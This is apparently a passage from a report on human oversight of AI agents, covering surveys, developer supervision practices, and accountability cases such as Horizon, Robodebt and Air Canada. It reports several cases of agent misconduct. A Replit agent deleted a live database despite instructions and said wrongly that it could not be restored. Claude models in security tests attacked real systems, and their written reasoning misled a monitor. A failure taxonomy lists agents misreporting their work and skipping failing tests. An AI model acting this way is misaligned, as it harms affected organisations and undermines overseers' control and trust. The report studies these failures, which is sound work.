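The survey had no rating question about final authority, so the subject came up only when people described in their own words how the AI should do the task. One person wanted an agent to find an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work but want to keep some involvement, oversight or the final say. However, people explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of the usable answers. Many people probably take such a right for granted, so the share who want it may be much higher, but the survey can't show that most people want it.

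### Workers and experts

An earlier survey covered only paid work. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. They also asked 52 AI experts what agents could do at the time, and placed both sets of answers on a five-level Human Agency Scale.

| Level | Role of the person |
|---|---|
| H1 | None; the agent handles the task alone |
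| H2 | Gives minimal input |
| H3 | Equal partner; the two do better together than either would alone |
| H4 | Gives input that the agent needs to complete the task |
| H5 | Is involved continuously; the agent can't function otherwise |

H3 was the dominant choice in 45.2% of occupations. Shao and colleagues interpret this as a wish for equal partnership, but the answer option had the weaker wording "Moderate Collaboration Needed". The question was also about how much collaboration the task would need, not how much the worker would like. A clerk who wants to hand over her invoices but doubts that an agent can manage them alone might well choose H3. The definition of H3 also assumes that the worker and the agent do better together than either does alone, but experiments have often found otherwise.

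In a separate question, workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do all of it. For 46.1% of tasks, the average answer was above "moderately". Only 7% of tasks averaged "a lot" or higher, and 6% averaged "slightly" or lower. An average near the middle can hide disagreement, because it could mean that half of the workers want to hand over the task entirely and half want to keep it.

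The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In spoken interviews, 28% of workers expressed worries or negative feelings about using AI. Distrust of its accuracy or reliability was the main concern for 45% of them, and fear of losing their job for 23%.

Workers in Shao and colleagues' survey tended to want more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. Wheeler and colleagues report that this was true for nearly half of the tasks. The gap may partly reflect values, because a worker may want to keep a task that an agent could do. The two groups may also disagree about facts. Workers know details of their jobs that an AI researcher may overlook, and the experts agreed with one another only moderately. The experts' ratings also date from early 2025. They would probably consider less human involvement necessary with today's agents, but workers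 may have changed their minds too. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task.

### Where developers draw the line

Software developers have more experience with agents than most workers. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. They used the written answers of 448 developers to work out the most autonomy each would accept for a given kind of task.

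They distinguish two boundaries. AI crosses the action boundary when it produces the work instead of only making suggestions, and the decision-making boundary when a person's approval becomes optional. In the factory, an agent that prepares a payment for the clerk to approve has crossed only the action boundary, while an agent that pays unless she stops it has crossed both.

Most developers accepted AI producing work under their oversight. They accepted less AI autonomy in design, in work with other people, and in tasks they saw as part of who they are. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI act on it, but developers were more willing to let AI decide when a task was more mentally demanding. Demanding tasks are often hard to check as well, so people may give up the final say where they are least able to judge the result.

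Choudhuri and colleagues invited 8,000 developers, and 1,193 responded. The researchers left out 412 otherwise usable responses because the written answers were empty or something like "nope" or "n/a". Some of those developers may have been in a hurry. Others may have meant that there was nothing they would keep from AI, in which case leaving them out makes developers look more cautious than they are.

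### What supervising an agent involves

Two studies looked at how developers supervise coding agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then had them draw a diagram of how they supervise. The researchers also analysed 102 Reddit discussions.

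Both studies found that supervision starts well before the agent does.

| When | What developers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Set limits and give background | List files that the agent must never delete |
| Before the task | Plan with the agent | Have it ask questions until the goal is clear |
| While the agent works | Watch, or wait | Read its reasoning for a while, then do something else |
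| Afterwards | Review the result | Read the changes, run tests, try the new feature |
| Afterwards | Correct it | Write a new prompt, or edit the code by hand |
| For next time | Update standing material | Keep a file of the agent's past mistakes |

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent at work. They usually broke a job into small tasks, so each run was short and they could check the result afterwards. Stepping in during a run was often not worthwhile. One developer found that an agent kept going wrong after a correction, so he stopped it, changed the prompt and started again.

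Park and colleagues treat waiting for an agent as a separate stage. Some developers used the time to plan work for another agent, and one sometimes watched YouTube. Developers can usually undo an agent's changes, so turning to something else while it works isn't necessarily neglect.

Developers in the Reddit discussions put much of their effort into planning so that they would have less work later. They listed the files an agent could change, what it had to leave alone, and what would count as finished. Some had one model write a plan and another criticise it. Several reported that a good plan let an agent work for long periods without correction, but Park and colleagues did not measure whether better planning reduced errors.

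Developers also passed some of the checking to other systems. One had models from different companies review each other's work because each had its own blind spots, which is a practical response to shared mistakes. Others supervised agents with traditional software, using hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at a fixed point, for example to test the code after every edit. One developer explained that an agent may gradually stop following a written instruction as its working memory fills up, but a hook runs every time.

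Some participants still did part of the work themselves so that they would continue to understand it. One developer periodically rewrote a risky piece of code without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar unaided practice, although this developer did it without being told to.

### Shortcuts in reviewing

Reviewing an agent's code is tiring because there is a lot of it and the developer did not write it. When the agent fixes one problem, it may also change something else, so the developer has to read everything again. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that developers take.

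Some developers check the agent's plan and assume the agent followed it. Some treat passing tests as proof that the code is right. Many skim the code or the agent's summary for anything odd. Developers tend to trust the agent when they don't know the programming language or library. One had released a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and that the lines "looked legit".

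Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair when the developer matches the shortcut to the stakes. Several let an agent work freely on a prototype, while one who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked. Trusting the agent with unfamiliar code is harder to defend, since developers then rely on it most where they are least able to notice its mistakes. Tests are a better shortcut, but only for the faults they cover, as the experiment with silent defects showed.

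### The right number from the wrong method

Even a correct result can hide a mistake. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents can do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept. (Passi also worked on the interviews with developers, so the two studies are not fully independent.)

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed and then average those across the group. It produced a tidy file with numbers close enough to the right answer to pass. When the team checked how the agent had got them, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

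Suppose five flies average 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 millimetres a second. The group average is 14, and an agent that looks only at the third fly also gets 14. If it had picked the first fly, it would have answered 10, which is almost a third too low. Checking only the final number wouldn't show whether the agent had averaged all five flies or looked at just one, so a scientist who relied on that check might use the same agent on the next experiment and publish a false result.

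The lead researcher also described an error that is easy to miss on a graph. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame. To quickly check whether an analysis of a walking fly made sense, he looked at whether its left and right front legs moved alternately. The legs on the graph can still alternate when the labels are one frame out, so this check would not reveal the error.

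The team disagreed about how much of the method to put in the prompt. With a short prompt, the agent had to work out the steps itself and might make wrong assumptions. A long prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, as the project's supervisor put it, so that the agent only had to assemble it. In a test of agents, that makes the result a poor measure of the agent's ability. It is fine for someone who just wants the work done, but writing out the method may take as long as doing the task.

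Passi and Singh argue that a supervisor needs to know what an agent can do, see what it is doing, control it and step in before it is too late. In the agents they studied, developers had put most of their effort into ways for supervisors to step in, such as a pause button, which is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Complete records don't solve this problem. In one example they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Passi and Singh want developers to show users the few signs that matter for their task, and employers to give supervisors enough time and the authority to stop an agent.

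The laboratory found the mistake with the flies because its job was to look for such mistakes. The fieldwork shows what a thorough check can involve, but not how often scientists check this thoroughly when they use agents for their own research.

### Failures that people forget or miss

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected complaints about agents from 163,487 Reddit posts. They counted a case as a failure if the agent carried out a task in a way the user did not expect, and left out cases where the agent lacked the ability. Using a language model, they found 6,623 failures, which they sorted into 23 kinds and seven groups.

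| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Keeps running without making progress |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Departs from a plan that the user approved |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | Reports a change that it never made |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Takes a serious step without asking |
| Social conduct | 6.8% | Gives wrong answers confidently |
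| Exposing information | 2.5% | Reveals customers' names |
| Meeting the target but not the purpose | 1.9% | Skips the failing tests so that the rest pass |

Departures from the expected course, such as an approved plan, made up 11.5% of the reported failures, and agents' false reports of their own actions made up another 10.3%. Developers who take the two shortcuts of reading only the plan and the summary could miss both kinds of failure. These percentages are shares of what people complained about, so they don't measure how often agents fail.

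Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, first asking each to recall a time when an agent had not met their expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure that fit the researchers' definition, and the answers covered just 14 of the 23 kinds. Participants then read short scenarios, each about one kind of failure, and said whether they had experienced it. This time, at least one person recognised each kind. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it at the start. Across all 23 kinds, how often people recalled a failure unprompted had no clear relation to how often they recognised it.

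A scenario can also lead participants to report a failure that they only half remember, so the second set of answers may overstate how many had experienced each kind. The answers may understate the number for kinds that are hard to notice, which participants reported experiencing less often. Participants also rated the more serious kinds as harder to notice. Only 5 of 17 reported that an agent had bypassed a security control, but some of the other 12 may have had this happen without noticing.

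People most often proposed better instructions when asked what they would change after a failure. Those who had experienced the failure tended to suggest this or checking more by hand, while those who were only imagining it were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. People who had experienced the failure may know from practice what works, but instructions work only if the agent follows them, and manual checks only if the person keeps making them. Restricting permissions protects the user without relying on either.

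### Where words and records disagree

Some of what people say matches usage records. Developers say they focus on planning and leave most of the execution to the agent, and Anthropic's coding sessions show a similar division. They also say they seldom watch agents at work, which fits the growing use of automatic approval among experienced users. But all this evidence comes from people who use coding agents heavily, so the findings may not apply to accountants or nurses.

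Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude use in Anthropic's records from December 2024 and January 2025. They take this as a sign that usage records miss what many workers want. That may be right, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing those occupations' share of employment. If they employ about 1% of all workers, their workers used Claude about as much as everyone else. Workers may also want automation that their employer hasn't bought or doesn't allow.

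People may also act differently from their stated wishes when an agent asks for approval. Yan's participants mostly wrote rules telling the agent to ask, then approved most of the unrequested actions it asked about. People answering a survey imagine reading each request carefully, and may not consider how they would handle repeated requests when busy. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may change once people experience an agent's errors and benefits.

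Social desirability, the wish to give answers that make one look good, probably also affected the answers, though none of these researchers measured it. Developers know they are supposed to review code, and most of those Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed were talking to someone from their own company. That makes their admissions of skimming more believable than their claims to read every line. Park and colleagues partly avoided this bias by watching people work, but a developer sharing her screen and thinking aloud may check more than she would alone.

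People may also give honest but wrong answers, because they don't remember their own checking well and can't report a failure they never noticed. The programmers who were confident in code with a silent defect would probably have told an interviewer that they had checked it properly.

None of these studies compared what people said about their checking with a log of their ordinary work. The factory could do this fairly easily by asking the clerk how many of last month's new bank accounts she confirmed by phone, then looking up how long each approval request was open on her screen and whether the phone records show a call. If she approved a payment after four seconds and there is no call to the supplier that week, she didn't confirm the account, even if she remembers doing so.

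## Failures in use and who was held responsible

If a clerk approves a fraudulent payment after looking at it for four seconds, the log shows her name. It doesn't name the manager who sent her 300 requests that day, or the developer who left the payee's new account number off the screen. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, although she had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, at the person's expense.

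One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the plane. French investigators listed the crew's response, training and the aircraft's feedback among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane. American certification rules count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set time to take over, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed.

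Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made a fatal mistake, but she argues that their share of the blame was larger than their share of the control. She sees the same risk in a 2018 crash in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors never charged Uber.

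Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mostly in the first days after a well-publicised accident, and where the system worked as its designers intended. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced them to a software error, and newspapers blamed the computer instead of the technicians. She is writing about public blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. She is not arguing against automation, which she says has made flying much safer overall.

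### Branch accounts that didn't balance

The British Post Office scandal is a much larger case and involved traditional software. From 1999, branches kept their accounts on Horizon, a system developed by the IT company Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office treated it as the subpostmaster's debt or as theft. Eastern Eye's *£1bn paid to postmasters in Horizon scandal, says UK government* reports more than 900 prosecutions between 1999 and 2015. Many subpostmasters had to repay money that had never been missing, and some went to prison. The public inquiry gave a slightly higher figure of about 1,000 people wrongly convicted and saw a "real possibility" that 13 took their own lives as a result, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

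Subpostmasters were the first to see the wrong totals, but they couldn't see the cause. Fujitsu's engineers could investigate the software, and the High Court found in 2019 that they could also change a branch's accounts remotely. According to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*, the inquiry's chairman concluded that Post Office employees, senior and junior, "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. English courts presumed that a computer worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it didn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence.

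The Post Office case fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone in almost every respect. The subpostmasters were held responsible for figures they didn't control, and their convictions helped preserve the belief that Horizon was reliable. The timing differs from what Elish expected, because the cases came up separately in local courts over 16 years, without a single accident or a rush of headlines. Slow discovery gave the Therac-25 investigators time to find the real cause, but it left each subpostmaster facing the charge alone. The more important difference may be that the Post Office investigated and prosecuted subpostmasters itself while also depending on Horizon.

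The Post Office spent £100 million defending the group action in which the High Court ruled in 2019 that computer errors had caused the shortfalls. In 2024 Parliament passed an act that had overturned 611 convictions by early 2026, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). Fixed-sum compensation offers took an average of 143 days, against a target of 30. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants and settled 87% of the Horizon claims it had received. These figures come from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, which also sets a deadline of July 2027 for new claims over convictions.

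Taxpayers have paid for this. Fujitsu's European head told Parliament in January 2024 that the company was "morally obligated" to contribute, but more than two years later it had paid nothing, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses*. No one has yet been tried for their part in this. Police are waiting for the inquiry's final report before they recommend charges, and the report is due in September 2026 at the earliest, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*. In the apology published by Post Office (2025) when the first volume appeared, the organisation's chair said that "lots of people made choices over two decades" that caused serious harm. That is probably true, but the statement doesn't identify who made which choice.

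### A debt worked out from an average

Software faults made Horizon's figures wrong, whereas Australia's Robodebt scheme correctly applied a rule that was itself wrong. From 2015, the government compared the earnings reported by people on benefits with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but tax records often showed only the total for a longer period, so the scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights.

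Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits in the second half. She correctly reports zero income for those 13 fortnights. The system averages her earnings over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 a fortnight. It then counts that A$500 as unreported income for each fortnight she was on benefits, and calculates that she owes money.

Officials had previously investigated such mismatches, for example by asking the employer for pay records. The new process left that work to the person on benefits, who might have to find payslips from several years earlier. If she didn't reply or couldn't find them, the department used the average. The government had therefore removed the people best placed to notice that an average doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. It also disregarded warnings. Australia's Royal Commission into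 the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that department lawyers had advised in 2014 that the plan was unlawful without new legislation. From 2017, members of a review tribunal ruled against individual debts. The department accepted those rulings without appealing but kept using averages for everyone else.

The people who supposedly owed the money were blamed first. Debt collectors pursued some of them, and a minister warned on television in 2016 that people who owed money might go to prison. The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt based on averaging was invalid. By then it had collected about A$750 million from some 380,000 people. It repaid the money, added A$112 million in a 2021 settlement, and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million. The royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2024 the Public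 Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct.

Robodebt had no operator comparable to a pilot, so Elish's concept doesn't apply in its standard form. But she also discusses drivers who were blamed for running into the back of Google's cautious self-driving test cars, although the way the cars drove may have contributed. Benefit recipients were in a similar position, because they had no control over the system but the process made them responsible for correcting its errors.

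### Parents whom a model selected for checks

The Dutch tax authority used a predictive model to score applications for childcare benefits and choose which ones an official should check. The model had learned from past applications, and its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), found that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of the score. An official in that position has decision authority but doesn't know what to look for, and may take the selection itself as a sign that something is wrong.

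The worst harm came from how officials and courts applied the law; a high score alone didn't ruin anyone. If a parent had received 10,000 euros and couldn't show that she had paid her own small share of the childcare costs, she could have to repay all of it. The highest administrative court upheld this approach until 2019. Many families also came under suspicion because investigators were looking into their childcare agency, not because of the model. Blaming only the algorithm would therefore understate the responsibility of many of the people involved.

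The authorities first blamed parents, wrongly treating thousands of them as fraudsters. The blame did not shift to the reviewing officials, who could have become a moral crumple zone. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee spread responsibility over the tax authority, ministers, parliament itself and the courts. The cabinet resigned the next month, and the same prime minister formed the next one. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined it 2.75 million euros in 2021, partly for using nationality in a discriminatory way, so one public body paid another. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, who each receive at least 30,000 euros.

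### An airline and its chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake concerns a much smaller sum. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to DWW, a law firm, the chatbot suggested buying a ticket at the normal price and applying for the reduction after the trip. It also linked to the airline's policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought the ticket and applied, but the airline refused.

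Air Canada controlled both the policy and the chatbot, and could have tested whether the chatbot's answers matched the policy. But it first blamed the customer, Moffatt. It admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", Business Law Today reports, but pointed out that the correct information was one click away. It also said that Moffatt hadn't followed the proper procedure, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*.

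Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. The small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Daly, Allan and Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of it less than another. Mondaq reports that the tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages after finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

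Elish's concept predicts that a company will protect the technology by blaming a person. Air Canada tried to blame Moffatt, but it also tried to protect itself by blaming the chatbot. Both attempts failed, perhaps because no employee stood between the chatbot and the customer and the tribunal could hold only the airline responsible.

The case is also weaker evidence about generative AI than its fame suggests, because the chatbot may have chosen from answers that someone wrote in advance. The conversation took place in the month when OpenAI first released ChatGPT, and accounts of the ruling mention only an "automated chatbot". The ruling's reasoning would apply to either kind of chatbot. Some lawyers have filed court papers citing precedents that ChatGPT invented, and in 2023 a New York judge fined two of them and their firm. These lawyers were not moral crumple zones, because they could have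 looked up each case before signing.

### An agent that deleted a live database

An agent can do damage before anyone has read what it wrote. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He told it repeatedly to make no more changes without his permission. The agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

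Lemkin had given the instruction, but Replit had decided what the agent could do if it didn't follow it. The agent worked directly on the live database, with no separate copy for development and nothing to block a deletion. Lemkin couldn't have stopped a command that ran in moments. He could only have noticed beforehand that the setup was dangerous, which is a lot to expect of a customer when Replit sold the product to people who couldn't program.

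Much of the early attention went to the agent, which had produced a message saying that it "panicked". A language model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of what caused it, and such a confession also draws attention away from the missing safeguards. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, didn't rely on the agent's account. Within days he called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones. The company, which had the most control, took responsibility first, without Lemkin, the user, having to answer for the deletion.

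### Tests that reached real systems

The Claude incidents had no such user. AI companies test how well their models can break into computers to learn what protection a model needs before release. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations during such tests. It published its fullest assessment in September. The prompts described everything as a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. The seven runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no human input between actions. In one run, harmful software that the model had published ran on 15 outside systems.

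Two companies had set the instructions. Anthropic wrote prompts that contained a false statement about internet access and did not list the systems that were off limits. Its testing partner, Irregular, built the environment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers invented a company name for one test and did not notice that it matched a real web address. Irregular adds that the model's instructions included the internal addresses where it should find its target. The two accounts are compatible, since the instructions could give the target's location without listing the systems that were off limits.

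Neither company noticed the incidents for months. The earliest was in January, and Anthropic began searching only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into another company's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that two of the affected organisations had detected nothing when Anthropic told them, and that Anthropic had not yet reached a third. It lists several checks that might have helped, including testing the connections before the runs and monitoring the logs during them.

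More monitoring might not have been enough. Anthropic later ran one of its AI monitors on the most serious incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which misled the monitor. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only the instructions, its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. This is an example of the shared mistakes that Catalini and colleagues worry about, and it suggests that a monitor should sometimes judge an agent's actions without reading its explanation.

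### Three accounts of the same failure

Early press coverage focused on the model. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, described an escape, although the models had used a connection that people had left open. In its first report, Anthropic instead described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. It said it would make changes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

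By September Anthropic had partly changed its mind. It still said that the incidents wouldn't have happened in a properly isolated environment, but it also found that the models had behaved badly. They had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. In the most serious run, the model's reasoning clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign that it was on the real internet only about 1% of the time. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. Anthropic conceded that in July it had relied too much on the model's stated beliefs.

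Researchers replayed parts of that run and inserted a message identifying the systems that were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A person who gives an agent a clear limit at the start of a 30-hour job can't count on the agent still following it at the end.

Some of the model's behaviour also goes back to a decision people made during its training. Anthropic had one version of this model, Claude Mythos 5, that was trained partly on exercises rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. It released a version trained without them because staff found that version more usable and tests showed only a small difference in behaviour. Anthropic now calls this decision a mistake that probably contributed to the problem.

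Irregular argues that the real website was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in, and that the incident shows nothing notable about any one of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* places the main fault with the supply chain for tests, since one partner had built all four. But Irregular reports that the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation, so an open connection alone didn't lead to an attack. A setup mistake can't explain another case, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model still took unauthorised actions.

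All of these accounts come from organisations with a stake in how the incidents are judged. The Record reports that security professionals found the companies' disclosures less complete than is usual elsewhere in the technology industry. Anthropic has given the evaluator METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026) explains that it is unsettled who would have to compensate the affected organisations. CBS News reports that the US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

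Elish's concept fits these incidents least well because it requires a person near the machine, and nobody was watching. Early blame fell on the model instead. A model can't pay for the damage, though blaming it may seem harmless because it can't lose its job or go to prison. If the public accepts that the model is to blame, the people who configured the test, wrote the prompt and chose the training may face fewer questions.

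### Who had the evidence

Who got the blame in these six cases seems to have depended more on who had the evidence than on how near people were to the machine.

| Case | Blamed first | Who had the evidence | Who has paid or answered so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Subpostmasters | The Post Office and Fujitsu | Taxpayers |
| Robodebt | People on benefits | The government had the legal advice; recipients had to find old payslips | Taxpayers; 12 officials found in breach of their code |
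| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents | The tax authority had the scores; parents had to document their costs | Taxpayers; the cabinet resigned |
| Air Canada | The customer | The customer had a copy of the chat | The airline |
| Replit | The agent | The customer could see what the agent had done | Replit |
| Claude tests | The model | Anthropic and Irregular | Undecided |

In the first three cases, a public body presented a computer's output and an individual had to disprove it without seeing how the computer had produced it. Moffatt and Lemkin could show what the system had told them, and both got an answer from the company fairly quickly. Other differences may also explain the quicker answers. Governments can collect debts by force, while a company may lose customers if it treats them badly, and Moffatt's claim was cheap to settle. Six cases are too few to tell which of these differences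 mattered.

The pattern still suggests that an employer should let the factory clerk who approves payments keep a copy of what her screen showed at the time, along with a record of any warnings it left out. If only the finance department and the software supplier can see the records, then she, much like a subpostmaster, lacks the evidence to dispute blame for an error.

### Why the cases can't rank the systems

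Horizon and Robodebt did so much damage because large organisations used them on hundreds of thousands of people and had the power to demand money. An agent with the same power and an equally bad rule could do at least as much damage, so these cases do not show that rule-based software is the most dangerous kind, even though it harmed the most people.

The cases also don't give failure rates, because the number of decisions that went right is mostly unknown. Nobody has published how many travellers Air Canada's chatbot advised correctly, or how many of Horizon's balances were wrong. The Claude tests are an exception. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and Anthropic's first review found them in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. But people had told the models in these tests to break into computers and had switched off the usual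 safeguards, so neither figure helps much in estimating how often an agent that pays invoices would fail.

Whether a failure becomes known depends on whether someone complains or investigates. Moffatt went to a tribunal over less than 900 dollars, which most people probably wouldn't do. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents, and a continuing review of test transcripts found other unintended actions. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that in one of these, a Claude model practising tasks on random web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing, and the police flagged it as spam. Failures can also take a long time to be established, as the High Court ruling on Horizon came 20 years after the system was introduced. Agents have been in wide use for only a few years, so their worst failures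 may not be known yet.

Even a well-documented incident can be misleading. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest of three models had stopped by itself when it recognised that its target was real. When researchers later restarted that run from earlier points, the model continued its attack in most of the replays, and Anthropic now says the stop may have been luck.

Inquiries and courts rarely hear about errors that someone caught in time. If a clerk phones a supplier and stops a fraudulent payment, the only trace may be a note in the file. Collections of failures therefore make human oversight look less effective than it is. To compare its four systems fairly, the factory would have to run them all on the same invoices, including some with planted errors.

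## Legal duties of oversight and liability

Liability law determines who has to pay after a system has harmed someone. Other laws apply earlier, and require companies to make sure that a person can check, overrule or stop certain systems they build or use. Most of these newer duties fall on the developer and on the organisation that uses the system. Individual users, such as the factory's clerk, have few legal duties specific to AI, though they still have ordinary duties to their employers and, in some jobs, to a profession.

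### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, bars organisations from subjecting someone to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards, such as the right to have a human review the case and the right to contest the outcome.

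Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "confirm" on whatever the computer produces. Human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

The rule is harder to apply when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks and other firms a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

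The EU's Court of Justice rejected this division of roles in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The judges also reasoned that if only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it usually doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it. The ruling therefore gives the duty to explain to the company that has the kind of evidence the subpostmasters lacked.

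The ruling did not ban credit scores, and it left the German court to decide whether German law authorised this one. The ruling also depends heavily on the facts. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the judges relied on the German court's description of how banks behave, and that it was less clear that a score could be a decision at all.

The judgment gives no way to measure "strongly". Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with a low score. If its staff would have refused 90 of them from their files alone, the score changed five decisions. If they would have refused 40, it changed 55. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so it can't show how much the score influenced the staff. A bank could measure that influence by hiding the score from its staff in a random sample of applications, much as the Dane County court did with its judges.

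In another credit case in February 2025, the Court of Justice added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company used their data, and that a mathematical formula alone isn't enough. Later that year, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by the digital rights group EDRi, a draft that member states were discussing no longer contained the change.

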